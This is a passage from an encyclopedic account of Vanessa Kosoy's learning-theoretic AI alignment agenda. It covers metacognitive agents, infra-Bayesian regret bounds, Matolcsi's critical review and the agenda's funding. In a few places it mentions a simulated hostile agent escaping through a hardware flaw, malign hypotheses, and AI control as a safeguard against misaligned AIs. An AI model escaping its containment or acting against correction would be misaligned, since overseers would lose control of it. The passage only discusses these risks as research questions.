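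Running programs doesn't remove the other difficulty with traps. If one of two actions is fatal and the agent has no evidence about which, it can't find out by computing. The metacognitive approach only helps an agent draw the right conclusions from what it already knows. The assumption that programs are harmless can also fail, because a program might exploit a flaw in the hardware or simulate a hostile agent that escapes. Kosoy suggested randomizing the exact code the agent runs to make such exploits less likely to work.

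The framework covers some of the same ground as *logical induction*, the MIRI method behind her 2017 forecaster, in which a betting market assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Kosoy sees four shortcomings in it for her purposes:

- Its guarantee concerns the quality of beliefs. She wants one about how well the agent achieves its goals.
- It has no useful rate of convergence. The algorithm learns from theorems that arrive in a fixed order, which she calls "astronomically inefficient". A metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.
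- It is not concerned with keeping computation feasible.
- It doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own learning.

She set these requirements for metacognitive agents, and in 2023 no algorithm met them. Her most concrete starting point was the theory of learning automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states. Many results in this field are negative, but learning is efficient if the learner can ask what the machine outputs on a given input and whether a proposed copy of the machine is correct, with a counterexample if it isn't. The number of questions then grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. A metacognitive agent can find out what a program outputs by running it. It can't ask whether its copy is correct, but if it has to predict outputs anyway, it can use the copy to do so, and each mistake gives it a counterexample. The number of mistakes therefore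 also grows only polynomially.

### Expanding the safety envelope

This direction uses a weaker performance standard to deal with the part of the trap problem that computation can't solve. The proposal assumes that the agent knows from the start at least one safe action in every state it might reach safely. By taking these actions, it may discover that others are safe, and taking those may lead it to discover more. Kosoy proposes to compare the agent with the best policy that uses only actions the agent could discover to be safe in this way.

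Suppose a robot starts in a room where it earns 0.2 points per step. It can learn by looking around that the stairs are safe, and upstairs it would earn 0.6. Across the yard it would earn 1, but the yard may be mined, and the robot can't find out without stepping on it. Ordinary regret compares the robot with a policy that earns 1, and no learner can guarantee that it will match that policy. Under the new standard, the robot has to approach 0.6, which it can do.

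The assumption is similar to the one in delegative reinforcement learning, except that the agent's initial knowledge replaces the advisor. It has a similar problem. A rich prior always includes some hypothesis under which the stairs collapse on the hundredth visit, so the robot can never be certain that they are safe. Kosoy thought that finding an optimal way to take such risks was probably intractable. She hoped instead for a guarantee that applies whenever the agent's beliefs are close to a simpler set of beliefs under which it can discover safe actions one after another.

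### What changed after 2018

In 2018 Kosoy was pursuing or proposing five lines of work. By 2023 delegative reinforcement learning was no longer on her list of directions, and the other four remained in altered form.

| In 2018 | In 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations: an ideal agent with regret bounds | Problems 1 and 2 | Kept, and divided into narrower problems |
| Value learning protocols | PSI, with Problems 3 and 5 supplying the theory | Kept, but postponed |
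| Delegative reinforcement learning | Absent from the 18 directions | Dropped, though the safety envelope also starts from known safe actions |
| Daemons | Malign hypotheses, under Cartesian privilege and the alignment of the AI's beliefs | Renamed and absorbed |
| Recursive self-improvement | Metacognitive agents | Renamed |
| | Value ontology, Cartesian privilege and a descriptive theory of agents | New as main problems |

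The agenda had shifted from alignment protocols toward the theory of agents. Kosoy now called that theory the top priority and PSI "at best second priority" until it was much more advanced. She thought the case for a theory of agents was much stronger than the case for PSI, and expected the theory to help researchers analyse other proposals too, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge. PSI's role was to show that theory could lead to a complete proposal. She planned to develop it from an informal model into a rigorous toy model and then a semi-realistic one, which engineers could at least imagine building if all other AI research stopped for a hundred years.

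She gave deep learning theory a lower priority for different reasons. She thought it plausible that networks such as transformers, the design behind modern language models, already learn with something like the frugal prior she was looking for. But academics were already studying the question, and a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knew how to align it. Those are fair reasons for a small group to work on something else, but the agenda then relied on outsiders for the part of the theory most directly connected to existing AI systems, which is where Shah had expected proofs to stop matching reality. She also ranked corrigibility low because she doubted anyone could formalize it.

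### Kosoy's later review

The article also appeared on LessWrong, a forum that holds an annual vote on which older posts have lasted best. Kosoy reviewed her article for the vote on posts from 2023, whose results came out in February 2025, and still considered it the best overview of the agenda.

Kosoy reported progress on several of the old problems. She called the proposed fix for the monotonicity principle potentially very important for infra-Bayesian physicalism and PSI. Metacognitive agents seemed "increasingly important" to her, though she had not yet written an in-depth analysis of them. Szűcs was studying hidden rewards and had found some unexpected combinatorial structures. The problem of frugal compositional languages was still "very much open", but Kosoy had preliminary results. Appel had made substantial progress on infra-Bayesian regret bounds.

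Some lines of work were new. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* proposes a learning algorithm that arguably leads players of a repeated game to outcomes that no player could improve on without making another worse off. Kosoy now considered this the most promising approach to multi-agent systems. She had also invented *ambidistributions*, "a cute new mathematical gadget" for formalizing what it means for an agent to control something.

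### Whether the theory can arrive in time

In the 2023 article, Kosoy was fairly optimistic that LTA would lead to a solution to alignment, but much less sure that the solution would come soon enough. She thought that progress had been good relative to the hours people had put in, and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project. Most of the work still lay ahead, and she planned to speed it up by recruiting. She ended the article with "See you all in 2028!" and the footnote "I hope..."

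At the time of Kosoy's later review, there were still more open problems than people to work on them, and she called the number of competent researchers the bottleneck. This is consistent with her claim that the contributions of LTA researchers add up, but it also means that the plan to recruit had not yet brought in enough of them.

The other reviewers on LessWrong raised the possibility that AI systems might do the research, which the article had not considered. One thought the agenda was underrated for this reason. The reviewer wrote that people often talk about automating alignment research, but few think hard about what "those armies of researchers" should work on, and Kosoy's problems might be a large part of the answer. Another reviewer found the agenda elegant but thought safety work based on AIXI was overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research. A third called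 LTA very promising and wanted to see it combined with more empirical approaches, such as AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned.

The first two reviewers both expected automated research to matter but disagreed about whether it makes Kosoy's agenda more or less valuable. The agenda is partly suited to automation because its problems are mathematical and a computer can check a formal proof. But many of the 18 directions require finding the right definition, such as a notion of regret that treats passwords fairly or a measure of agency that credits an efficient optimizer. A proof checker can't verify that a definition captures what people meant by it. Even with fast automated help, those judgements would still be needed, and people would have to make them if the AI systems doing the work were not yet trustworthy.

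## A critical review and the regret bounds that followed, 2023–2025

David Matolcsi spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism on a fellowship from SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. He published *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* in February 2023, as the fellowship was ending. He had chosen the subject because it was the alignment agenda closest to his background in pure mathematics, and he came to think this was a poor reason. His main complaint was that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but very few theorems showing that an infra-Bayesian agent can do something AIXI can't. Kosoy has since partly answered this complaint in three papers about learning, one of them written with Appel.

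### The review

Matolcsi thought the output was impressive for two people working on hard problems for a few years. He found the theory well suited to Newcomb's problem and a real improvement on classical theory for nonrealizable problems, though he couldn't tell how large. He also took it as a good sign that infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), which Kosoy and Appel built for other reasons, gives an agent values that persist when its picture of the world changes.

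Matolcsi doubted that the theory would matter for real AI systems. As he understood it, the case for studying ideal agents resembles the case for studying perfect chess. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves by looking at its neural network, but one can prove that a perfect player never falls for a four-move checkmate, and then expect a strong program to be close enough to perfect that it won't either. He accepted this reasoning but thought the first dangerous AIs would be too far from the ideal for it to apply. He imagined an AI as good at taking over countries as Napoleon and as good at building weapons as the physicist Edward Teller. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but a theory of ideal agents wouldn't have helped the British generals predict him or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

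Kosoy hopes that people will build powerful AI on principles they understand, or that theorists will learn in what sense deep learning approximates an ideal agent. Matolcsi was sceptical of both and expected powerful AI to come from training processes that nobody understands.

He considered IBP a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle. He also found its mathematics so layered that he struggled to calculate even the simplest example. He was uneasy about the idea that all value lies in computations, because an agent with such values could simulate the moments of someone's life a thousand years apart, and partly out of order, without thinking anything was lost.

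Finally, Matolcsi would rather have an AI that people can correct than one that maximizes the values it has inferred. If the AI discovered that minds will form by chance long after the last stars have died, he would want it to tell people and not destroy the Earth because of some new priority. Kosoy had told him that people need to understand such questions far better before they build the AI. She thinks working out the mathematics is usually a better way to do that than philosophical argument, at least while the mathematical understanding is so shallow.

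He advised newcomers to pick a problem and try to build their own theory before reading Kosoy's, since the main evidence for infra-Bayesianism was her hunch about it.

### Guarantees in early 2023

Matolcsi backed up his main complaint in a technical companion post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*. It gives a formula for infra-Bayesian regret, the shortfall from what a law guarantees. Write E(π, Λ) for the expected reward of policy π when Murphy picks the worst distribution that the law Λ allows. Then

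Regret(π, Λ) = max over π′ of E(π′, Λ) − E(π, Λ)

If the law allows only one distribution for each policy, this is ordinary regret.

Kosoy had proved two general results about which laws an agent can learn. One concerns *infra-bandits*, laws that restrict the outcome of each action separately, with no memory of earlier rounds. The agent can learn them by usually taking the action with the best average and trying the others more and more rarely. Murphy knows the agent's policy and may try to mislead it. But if a law guarantees that action A earns at least 0.6 per round, A's average can't stay below 0.6, and the agent switches away from any other action whose average falls below A's. In the long run, the agent earns at least 0.6 per round whatever Murphy does. The other result covers worlds with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other despite Murphy,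 a condition that rules out traps.

These results don't settle how an agent behaves in a world that none of its hypotheses describes. Matolcsi first shows how badly a classical agent can do there. Suppose one action always loses 1 point more than another, and every hypothesis treats the observations as independent coin tosses. Consider a policy that takes the worse action for as long as the observations alternate perfectly between 0 and 1. The pattern soon breaks under every hypothesis, so the policy's expected loss is only about 2 points and its regret is very low. If the observations actually alternate forever, the policy always takes the worse action. Adding a hypothesis about alternation fixes this case, but the same flaw can reappear with any regular sequence that the hypotheses miss. Matolcsi gives the example of a sequence with 1s at the square-free positions, those not divisible by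 any square greater than 1.

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this flaw without a hypothesis that describes the whole sequence. Suppose each 1 is a misfortune that loses the agent 3 points, and the agent has a law under which positions divisible by 4 or 9 are always 0 and Murphy decides the rest. The law needs no rule for 25 or any larger square. If Murphy puts a 1 at all the remaining positions, which make up two thirds of the sequence, the agent loses 2 points per round. If he produces the square-free sequence, with 1s at about 61% of positions, the agent loses 1.82, or 2.82 if its policy responds to that sequence by taking the costly action. That policy's worst case is then at least 0.82 points per round worse than necessary, so an agent with low regret under this law can't follow it.

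Matolcsi still called the guarantees "pretty weak." Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent only with what a law guarantees, so it doesn't constrain the agent when the world turns out better than that. He gave the example of an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and expects the worst about everything else. Then the sun comes out and it finds a coin, which together matter more to it than avoiding a burn. None of its laws explains why Murphy would allow such luck, so the guarantee doesn't prevent it from touching the stove to celebrate. If the best guarantee is 0.5 points per round and the world would provide 0.8, the agent can waste 0.3 per round with zero regret.

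An obvious remedy is to add laws that limit bad luck, such as "I lose at most 0.2 points per round on average from events other than the stove." Matolcsi sees a problem in choosing the period over which to average. If the period is fixed at, say, 100 rounds, a world with longer and longer good and bad spells eventually violates every such law. If the period is the agent's whole life, the law has to specify how long that life is, and the agent may be unable to learn it. Under one such law, the stove burns the agent for the first half of its life and turns things to gold afterward, and the agent can test this only by spending half its life touching the stove.

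A contrived prior can also mislead an agent that follows the best policy under it. In another example, the agent observes a Morse code message promising a long run of good luck if it takes the costly action a while longer. Each time the luck fails to come, a new message appears with an apology and the same promise. If the prior gives more weight to truthful messages than to any other source of Morse code, the agent may obey for a sizeable part of its life. Both classical and infra-Bayesian agents can be misled this way, though Matolcsi thought a prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent it.

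### Kosoy's replies

In the discussion under the review, Kosoy cited an algorithm by Tian and colleagues and her own forthcoming work on bandits as evidence that reasonably good regret bounds exist for natural collections of laws. Nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good bound for worlds with hidden states, but she thought it very likely that one exists.

She added that it is easy to design an algorithm if one doesn't care how good the bound is. The agent can treat each complete policy as a lever on a slot machine and try them all. But this is blind trial and error, and even an agent that chooses between two actions in 20 situations has about a million policies to try. Kosoy wants the agent to exploit regularities in the world so it can skip most of them.

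One reader disputed the credit Matolcsi had given the theory for Newcomb's problem, arguing that the infinite reward in the Nirvana trick just builds in the desired answer by hand. Kosoy replied that newer versions of the mathematics don't need the trick. She thinks such problems matter because of what we can learn from them about learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in some Newcomb-like games, even with repeated play. An infra-Bayesian learner provably succeeds if the game is *pseudocausal*, which roughly means that the outcome doesn't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising.

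The version with transparent boxes and a perfect predictor isn't pseudocausal, and Kosoy leaned toward thinking that agents shouldn't be expected to succeed there. To succeed, an agent would have to keep following a hypothesis after seeing something the hypothesis rules out, but learning requires it to discard the hypothesis. The reader said he had higher expectations of learning agents. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem could be found.

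### Bandits with credal sets

Kosoy (2024) published the bandit results in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, her master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. A bandit is a gambling machine with several arms. The agent pulls one arm per round, and nothing carries over between rounds. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards.

The best-known algorithm for this version, Upper Confidence Bound (UCB), gives each arm the score

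average reward so far + 2 √(ln T / t)

where T is the total number of rounds and t is how often the agent has pulled that arm. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. If the optimistic score is accurate, the agent has found a good arm. If it isn't, the agent learns something that lowers the score, which can't happen very often. With K arms and rewards between −1 and 1, regret is at most

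8 √(K T ln T) + 3K

For two arms, that is 0.34 points per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.04 over a million. No algorithm can do much better in general, because every policy has regret of at least √(KT)/10 in some environment.

Kosoy replaced each arm's distribution with a credal set. Each round, the agent picks an arm and Murphy picks any distribution from that arm's set. This makes the problem a two-player zero-sum game, whose value is the highest average reward the agent can guarantee. Regret over T rounds is T times this value, minus the agent's total reward.

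Suppose arm 1 gives 1 point with a probability that Murphy can set anywhere from 40% to 90%, while arm 2 gives 1 point with probability 50%. Arm 1 guarantees an expected 0.4 points per round and arm 2 guarantees 0.5, so the value of the game is 0.5. An agent that pulls arm 2 for 1,000 rounds expects 500 points and has zero regret, even if arm 1 would have given an expected 900. An agent that pulls arm 1 every round has a regret of 100 if Murphy sets the probability to 40%.

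Suppose the agent also considers a second law, under which arm 1 pays with a probability between 60% and 90%, so the value is 0.6. An optimistic agent starts with arm 1. If the arm keeps paying at least 60% of the time, the agent earns what either law guarantees and never has to find out which is true. If Murphy sets the probability to 40%, the average after 100 pulls will be about four standard errors below 0.6. The agent can then rule out the second law and switch to arm 2, having lost about 10 points.

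Murphy gains nothing by giving high rewards at first. If he gives a reward 90% of the time for 500 rounds and then 40% of the time, arm 1's average takes another 750 rounds to fall to 0.6. By then the agent has earned 750 points, more than the 625 that the first law guaranteed.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, applies the same kind of optimism to much larger collections of laws. Among the laws it hasn't ruled out, it picks the one with the highest value and pulls that law's best arm until the average outcome is clearly outside the arm's credal set. Because credal sets are convex, if every distribution Murphy picks is in the set, so is their average, however much he varies them.

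The regret bound applies to laws that consist of linear equations about the probabilities of outcomes, with unknown coefficients. For example, an arm might be a treatment under which 70% of patients with a fever recover:

0.3 · P(fever, recovers) − 0.7 · P(fever, doesn't recover) = 0

The equation doesn't specify how many patients have a fever or what happens to the others. (The two-arm example shows how the game works, but the theorem doesn't directly cover it because an interval such as "40% to 90%" isn't an equation.) Standard linear bandits, in which expected reward is a linear function of an arm's features, are a special case.

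Like the classical bounds, the bound for IUCB grows roughly with the square root of T, and more slowly if the best arm's guarantee is clearly better than the others'. It also depends on the number of unknown parameters and on two quantities, S and R, that describe the geometry of the credal sets. S is a kind of sine of the angle at which the plane described by the equations meets the set of all probability distributions. When that angle is shallow, observed frequencies can nearly satisfy the equations and still be far from any distribution the law allows. Kosoy proved lower bounds in particular cases, which show that the dependence on all three quantities isn't just an artefact of her proof.

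### The decision-estimation coefficient

Kosoy's thesis needed a new algorithm and a long proof for one family of laws. For ordinary hypotheses, Dylan Foster and colleagues had already found a more general method in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021). They defined the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), a number that measures how hard a collection of hypotheses is to learn by acting.

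The DEC is the value of a game. The learner has a working guess M̄ about the world and chooses a probability distribution p over actions. An opponent then chooses the true model M, and the learner's loss is its regret minus a credit for what it learns:

DEC(γ) = min over p, max over M of E[ best(M) − reward(M, a) − γ · D²(M(a), M̄(a)) ]

Here a is an action drawn from p, best(M) is the highest expected reward available in M, and γ is the credit per unit of information. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the predictions of M and M̄. It can be scaled to range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the DEC is small, in every round the learner either loses little or learns something. Its total regret is limited because the amount it can learn is limited.

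A safe with 1,000 possible codes shows what the DEC measures. Opening it earns 1 point, and the learner's working guess is that no code works. However the learner spreads its attempts, at least one code has at most a 0.001 chance of being tried, and the opponent can make that code the right one. The learner then has an expected regret of at least 0.999 and gains at most 0.001 units of information. With γ = 10, the credit for that information offsets at most 0.01 points, so the DEC is still close to 1. The DEC therefore reflects the difficulty that the description-length bound did not capture in Kosoy's password example.

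Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to laws in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). In their "robust" version, M assigns a credal set to each action, and best(M) is the best reward the agent can guarantee. The distance is measured from the guess to the nearest distribution M allows. If the guess is that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and M allows anything from 40% to 60%, the distance is zero, because tosses that fit the guess are never evidence against M. If M allows only 60% to 70%, the squared distance is about 0.005, and it takes a few hundred tosses to tell the guess and M apart.

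They also replaced the credit γ with an information budget ε²:

DEC(ε) = min over p, max over μ of { E[best(M) − reward(M̄, a)] : E[D²(M̄(a) → M(a))] ≤ ε² }

The opponent now chooses μ, which distributes a total weight of at most 1 among the laws M. A closely related coefficient counts only laws that fit within the budget. In Appel and Kosoy's "fuzzy" version, a law that uses twice the budget can still get a weight of 1/2, so half of its regret counts. The fuzzy DEC is equivalent to using a credit γ and choosing its best value.

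For the safe, the learner does best by trying all codes equally often. The opponent can then use a total weight of 1,000 ε², capped at 1, which is also the value of the fuzzy DEC. A model that reveals less than 1/T units of information per round can go undetected for about T rounds, so the relevant budget is ε² = 1/T. Multiplying the DEC by T gives 1,000 points of regret for any T above 1,000. This is the right order of magnitude, since trying the codes one after another takes about 500 attempts on average.

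The paper's upper bound comes from an algorithm that keeps regret below a limit set by the DEC, and its lower bound shows that no algorithm can do much better. Kosoy pointed out that the algorithm forms its beliefs in much the same way as MIRI's logical inductors, which also inspired her 2017 forecaster. The new paper adds actions and a rate of convergence, both of which the 2017 theorem lacked.

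The two bounds do not match, but together they determine which collections of laws are *power-law learnable*, meaning that some algorithm keeps regret below C · Tᵃ for some constant C and some a less than 1. For example, if the lower bound for a collection grows like T^(1/2) and the upper bound like T^(3/4), the best exponent is unknown but must be below 1. The collection of all safes, with no limit on the number of codes, is not power-law learnable, because for any T there are safes with far more than T codes.

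Appel and Kosoy applied the theory to two special cases and improved on the best previous regret bounds in both. One is robust linear bandits, a setting close to that of Kosoy's thesis. The other is tabular robust reinforcement learning, in which the agent moves among a finite number of observable states and Murphy has some freedom over where each action leads. They did not address computational efficiency, and their algorithm may need far too much computation to be practical.

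### Predictions with several labels

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, considers a learner that only makes predictions, each of which may include several labels. Each hypothesis specifies which labels are possible for a given input. A prediction is correct if it includes the label that occurs and excludes every label that the true hypothesis rules out. The second condition stops the learner from always listing every label.

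Suppose a waiter tries to predict what each customer will order. All customers drink both tea and coffee, except perhaps one who drinks only tea. If the waiter predicts "tea or coffee" for the tea drinker, the prediction is wrong, but he never finds out, because the customer orders tea. If he predicts only "tea" for anyone else, they may order coffee. Kosoy relates her setting to the apple tasting problem, in which you find out whether an apple is good only by biting into it.

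The waiter can predict both drinks until a customer has ordered tea m times and never coffee, then predict only tea until the customer orders coffee. Over T visits, the waiter makes at most m mistakes with the tea drinker and at most T/m with everyone else. With 10,000 visits, m = 10 and m = 1,000 both allow up to 1,010 mistakes, while m = 100 allows 200. The maximum number of mistakes is lowest when m = √T, so it grows in proportion to √T.

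Other versions of the example are easier or harder. If there are only five customers, the waiter can predict tea for each of them until they order coffee, and he will make at most five mistakes however long he works. If each visit brings a new customer who drinks only one of the two, and nothing indicates which, he will be wrong about half the time. Kosoy proved that for any collection of hypotheses, the best achievable number of mistakes is always constant, proportional to √T or proportional to T, up to logarithmic factors.

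The natural applications Kosoy lists are lossless compression, recommendation algorithms and multivalued dynamical systems, in which the current state allows several next states. Multivalued systems connect this work to her search for frugal compositional languages. If a language describes the world one part at a time, its description of a delivery van can only list where the van might be in an hour, because that also depends on traffic. Her theorem classifies hypotheses of this kind by how many mistakes it takes to learn them, but it doesn't show that any language makes computing with them efficient, as "frugal" requires.

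*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies a related problem, in which several labels may be correct but the learner names only one. It compares three kinds of feedback. In the café example, the waiter might learn only one drink the customer would accept, one such drink and whether his own guess was acceptable, or every acceptable drink.

### How much of the criticism remains

The complaint that infra-Bayesianism had few results about learning is much weaker than it was in 2023, because Kosoy and Appel now have explicit rates for some natural collections of laws and a general way to tell which collections an agent can learn.

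Other parts of the criticism still stand. The new reinforcement learning result covers only agents that can see which state they are in, so it doesn't provide the bound for hidden states that Kosoy hoped for in 2023. The papers don't include a way to deal with traps, and the general theory doesn't come with a practical algorithm. A better regret bound also can't answer Matolcsi's point about Napoleon. Someone would need to show that real AI systems resemble the ideal agents closely enough for the theorems to be informative about them.

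The problem of wasted good luck also remains, because the new papers still measure regret against a guarantee. Vinayak Pathak, a reader of Gelb's introduction to infra-Bayesianism, had expected a different definition of regret. Pathak proposed keeping the ordinary regret of each environment and using a credal set C to express uncertainty about which environment is the true one:

max over ζ in C of E[ Regret(π, μ) ], with μ drawn from ζ

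This is the worst-case regret if C contains every distribution over the environments, and the average regret under a prior if C contains only one. Pathak's definition would penalize an agent for wasting good luck, because it compares the agent with the best policy for the actual environment. But a respondent pointed out that it doesn't address nonrealizability, because every μ is still a complete description of the world. Pathak agreed and said he had lost sight of the original goal.

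Other readers asked why an agent would assign probabilities to laws when laws exist because the agent can't assign probabilities. Kosoy answered that the truth may not be among the agent's hypotheses, but a useful law that leaves out some of the truth's details probably is. One could get a prior over laws by starting with a simplicity prior over complete hypotheses that are too complicated to use, then replacing each with a manageable law that describes it more coarsely. The main purpose of this prior is to let the agent take longer to learn complicated laws than simple ones. If an agent's average regret under the prior is 10 points, its regret under a law with a prior probability of 1% can be at most 1,000. Kosoy added that she and Appel don't use a prior in their papers, where the bounds hold for every law in the collection.

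Pathak also questioned a premise of the whole approach, that a learner can't handle hypotheses more complex than itself. Suppose a function assigns a number to every network of points and lines. One hypothesis is that the number is the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to one another, and the other is that it is the size of the largest group with no connections. No known algorithm computes either number efficiently in general. But a learner that can choose its own examples can tell the hypotheses apart with just one, a network of n points in which every pair is connected. The function's value for that network is n under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second.

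Pathak concluded that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole collection of hypotheses rather than on how hard each one is to compute. That seems right if the goal is only to identify the true hypothesis. But an agent whose reward depends on the number for some new network still has to calculate that number, and knowing which hypothesis is true doesn't make the calculation easier.

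## Funding from MIRI, grants, a prize and independent organizations

MIRI supported Kosoy's work for years, but by 2024 she and Appel needed other funders. Since 2020 they have also received money from charitable funds concerned with AI risk and a British government agency. The sums are modest, and the sources below contain no figures for several of them, including everything MIRI paid.

### MIRI's support

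Kosoy was associated with MIRI by 2016, and Petillo introduced her as an independent researcher whom MIRI supported. He did not say how much support she received. It is unclear when MIRI began to pay her, because a research associate is not necessarily an employee.

In 2023 and 2024 MIRI moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. In *The Big Nonprofits Post* (2024), a survey of charities for donors, Zvi Mowshowitz described Kosoy and Appel's agenda as "formerly funded by MIRI" and wrote that it now had to stand on its own. MIRI may still have given some money after that, since Kosoy lists it among her funders of the previous 12 months in an undated funding request. The request probably dates from 2025 or later, because it calls her group CORAL, a name Mowshowitz did not yet use in 2024.

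### The Long-Term Future Fund

In November 2020, three months after the first infra-Bayesianism posts appeared, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Kosoy $100,000. The LTFF makes grants mostly to individuals and mostly for work on AI risk. Her grant was the largest in a regular round of ten grants worth up to $355,000 in total. The next largest was at most $55,000.

Oliver Habryka, who explained the decision in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* report, was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. He considered technical research on AI risk one of the best things to fund, but had found very few researchers in the field who excited him. He thought Kosoy's work addressed the core of the alignment problem and could open up further lines of research.

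Habryka also admitted that he had not fully understood the agenda and had relied mainly on references. Researchers at MIRI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave strongly positive references, as did a few independent researchers. Almost all of them thought the agenda worth pursuing, though not all thought it the most promising direction in alignment. MIRI already had ties to Kosoy, so its recommendation was not fully independent, and the other references are stronger evidence. Habryka could judge some of Kosoy's work himself. He had benefited from her research on quantilization and inverse reinforcement learning, and he praised her critiques of other people's work.

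The LTFF supported Kosoy at least once more, since she names it in the same undated request.

### ALTER and its prize

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) is an Israeli nonprofit led by David Manheim. Its interests include AI policy, infectious disease and salt iodization. Kosoy was on its board of directors in 2023 and later became its director of AI research.

In 2022 she tried to recruit researchers through ALTER. She advertised a job for a mathematician in April, and in September she announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before October 1, 2023.

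Entrants could choose from eight topics, including learning in worlds with traps, infra-Bayesian logic, and the open problems listed in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. They could enter alone or as a team, with a paper or a series of forum posts. ALTER excluded its directors and anyone it employed or supported. It also excluded the judges, their partners and their closest relatives.

A winning entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties. Kosoy gave four examples of earlier results that would have qualified when they were new, all from her own work or her work with Appel. One was the main theorem about her 2017 forecaster.

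Kosoy would pick three finalists, and each judge would score each finalist from 0 to 4. ALTER would award the prize only if a finalist's total reached 12 out of 16.

Kosoy organized the prize mainly to hire people. ALTER would consider the winners for research positions, and she thought one advantage of a contest was identifying people who could work with minimal guidance. Entrants were therefore not promised mentoring, but she expected to comment on well-written proposals, and she and Appel often answered technical questions in an online chat group.

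The prize received one submission, which was not good enough to win. One reader had commented on the announcement that they were "far from good enough" to contribute.

I suspect the terms of the prize put people off. Lack of interest can't be the whole explanation, because by the end of 2023 well over 100 people had told ALTER they were interested in mathematical alignment research, though that field is broader than Kosoy's agenda. An entrant had to learn a theory that even sympathetic readers found very dense, then match some of Kosoy's best results without pay or supervision. Anyone who fell short would get nothing for what might be a year's work. A contest like this can find people who can already do the research, but it doesn't train new ones. Kosoy was soon preparing to mentor newcomers instead.

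### A grant to ALTER and a project in the United States

The largest grant with a published figure was $339,900, which ALTER received in the second half of 2023. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a good deal of work on AI risk. Published accounts of the grant differ.

ALTER reports that $316,900 came from Lightspeed Grants, specifically for learning theory and mathematical alignment. It attributes the remaining $23,000 to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants for Tallinn and other donors to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) instead lists the full $339,900 under Lightspeed Grants, in instalments of $316,900 and $23,000, and gives the purpose as "General Support".

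The stated purpose of the funding matters more than where the last $23,000 came from, because ALTER could have spent general support on its other projects. At the end of 2023, ALTER was still deciding how to divide the money, so it is unclear how much went to the agenda.

ALTER had received a grant connected with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Under a settlement, ALTER returned the money it had not already spent or committed, about two thirds of the grant. It then had enough to pay for its core operations through 2024, but the only other work it had funding for was learning theory.

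A new programme in the United States, independent of ALTER but supported by it, aimed to promote mathematical and learning-theoretic alignment research. Its fiscal sponsor was Ashgro, a charity that receives and manages money for projects that are not themselves charities. The programme took over earlier funding for hiring a researcher to work with Kosoy, and ALTER expected to fund research outside Israel through it. The programme hired Gergely Szűcs, who was finishing a project in infra-Bayesian physicalism and planned to work on regret bounds next.

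The American project was also called ALTER, but its donation page, *ALTER (Affiliate Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, gives a different full name.

### CORAL

By June 2025, Kosoy was research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), which seems to be the American ALTER Project under a new name. Its donation page, *Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) Project*, describes it in the same words as the ALTER Project's page, as a fiscally sponsored project that supports researchers in learning-theoretic alignment. If they are the same project, it began in 2023 and was renamed later.

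Kosoy was also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, an Israeli university. She writes in her forum profile that her PhD research and her research for CORAL and ALTER are "one and the same".

Kosoy gives the fullest account of CORAL's finances in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, the undated request already mentioned. She posted it on Manifund, a website where donors can finance charitable projects. The team was Kosoy and Appel, and they had spent about $400,000 in the past year. At that rate, ALTER's 2023 grant would have lasted them about ten months.

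The $400,000 came from five sources:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research
- a donor lottery managed by the charity Effective Ventures, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it goes
- the SFF
- the LTFF
- MIRI

The LTFF and MIRI paid Kosoy directly rather than CORAL. She did not say how much each source contributed.

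Kosoy wanted to hire a third researcher for about a year. The project's main subjects were metacognitive agents, situations with several agents, and "compositional learning theory", which would explain how a learner can exploit the way the world is built from parts. She said the plan could fail if CORAL did not find a suitable person, if that person was not skilled enough, or if the chosen line of research did not work. The request raised no money.

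### What donors and evaluators thought

Mowshowitz recommended CORAL in both 2024 and 2025, in almost identical words. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* rates his confidence in CORAL as high and its need for funding as medium. He thought the work was worth continuing "even if the progress isn't what one might hope". He regretted not having time to study the theory himself and called this a triage decision.

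His broader case for donating applied to all mathematical research of this kind. Few people do it, and real progress would be extremely valuable, so he thought it worth supporting even if the most likely result was too little progress to matter. He worried that such researchers might write papers that nobody reads or acts on. He also acknowledged that other ways to spend the money had become more urgent.

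Habryka and Mowshowitz both supported research that they had not been able to assess in detail. They mostly judged Kosoy's reputation, the importance of the problem, and how few other people were working on it. This is common when a funder has to choose among many technical fields, but it makes their support weak evidence about the mathematics.

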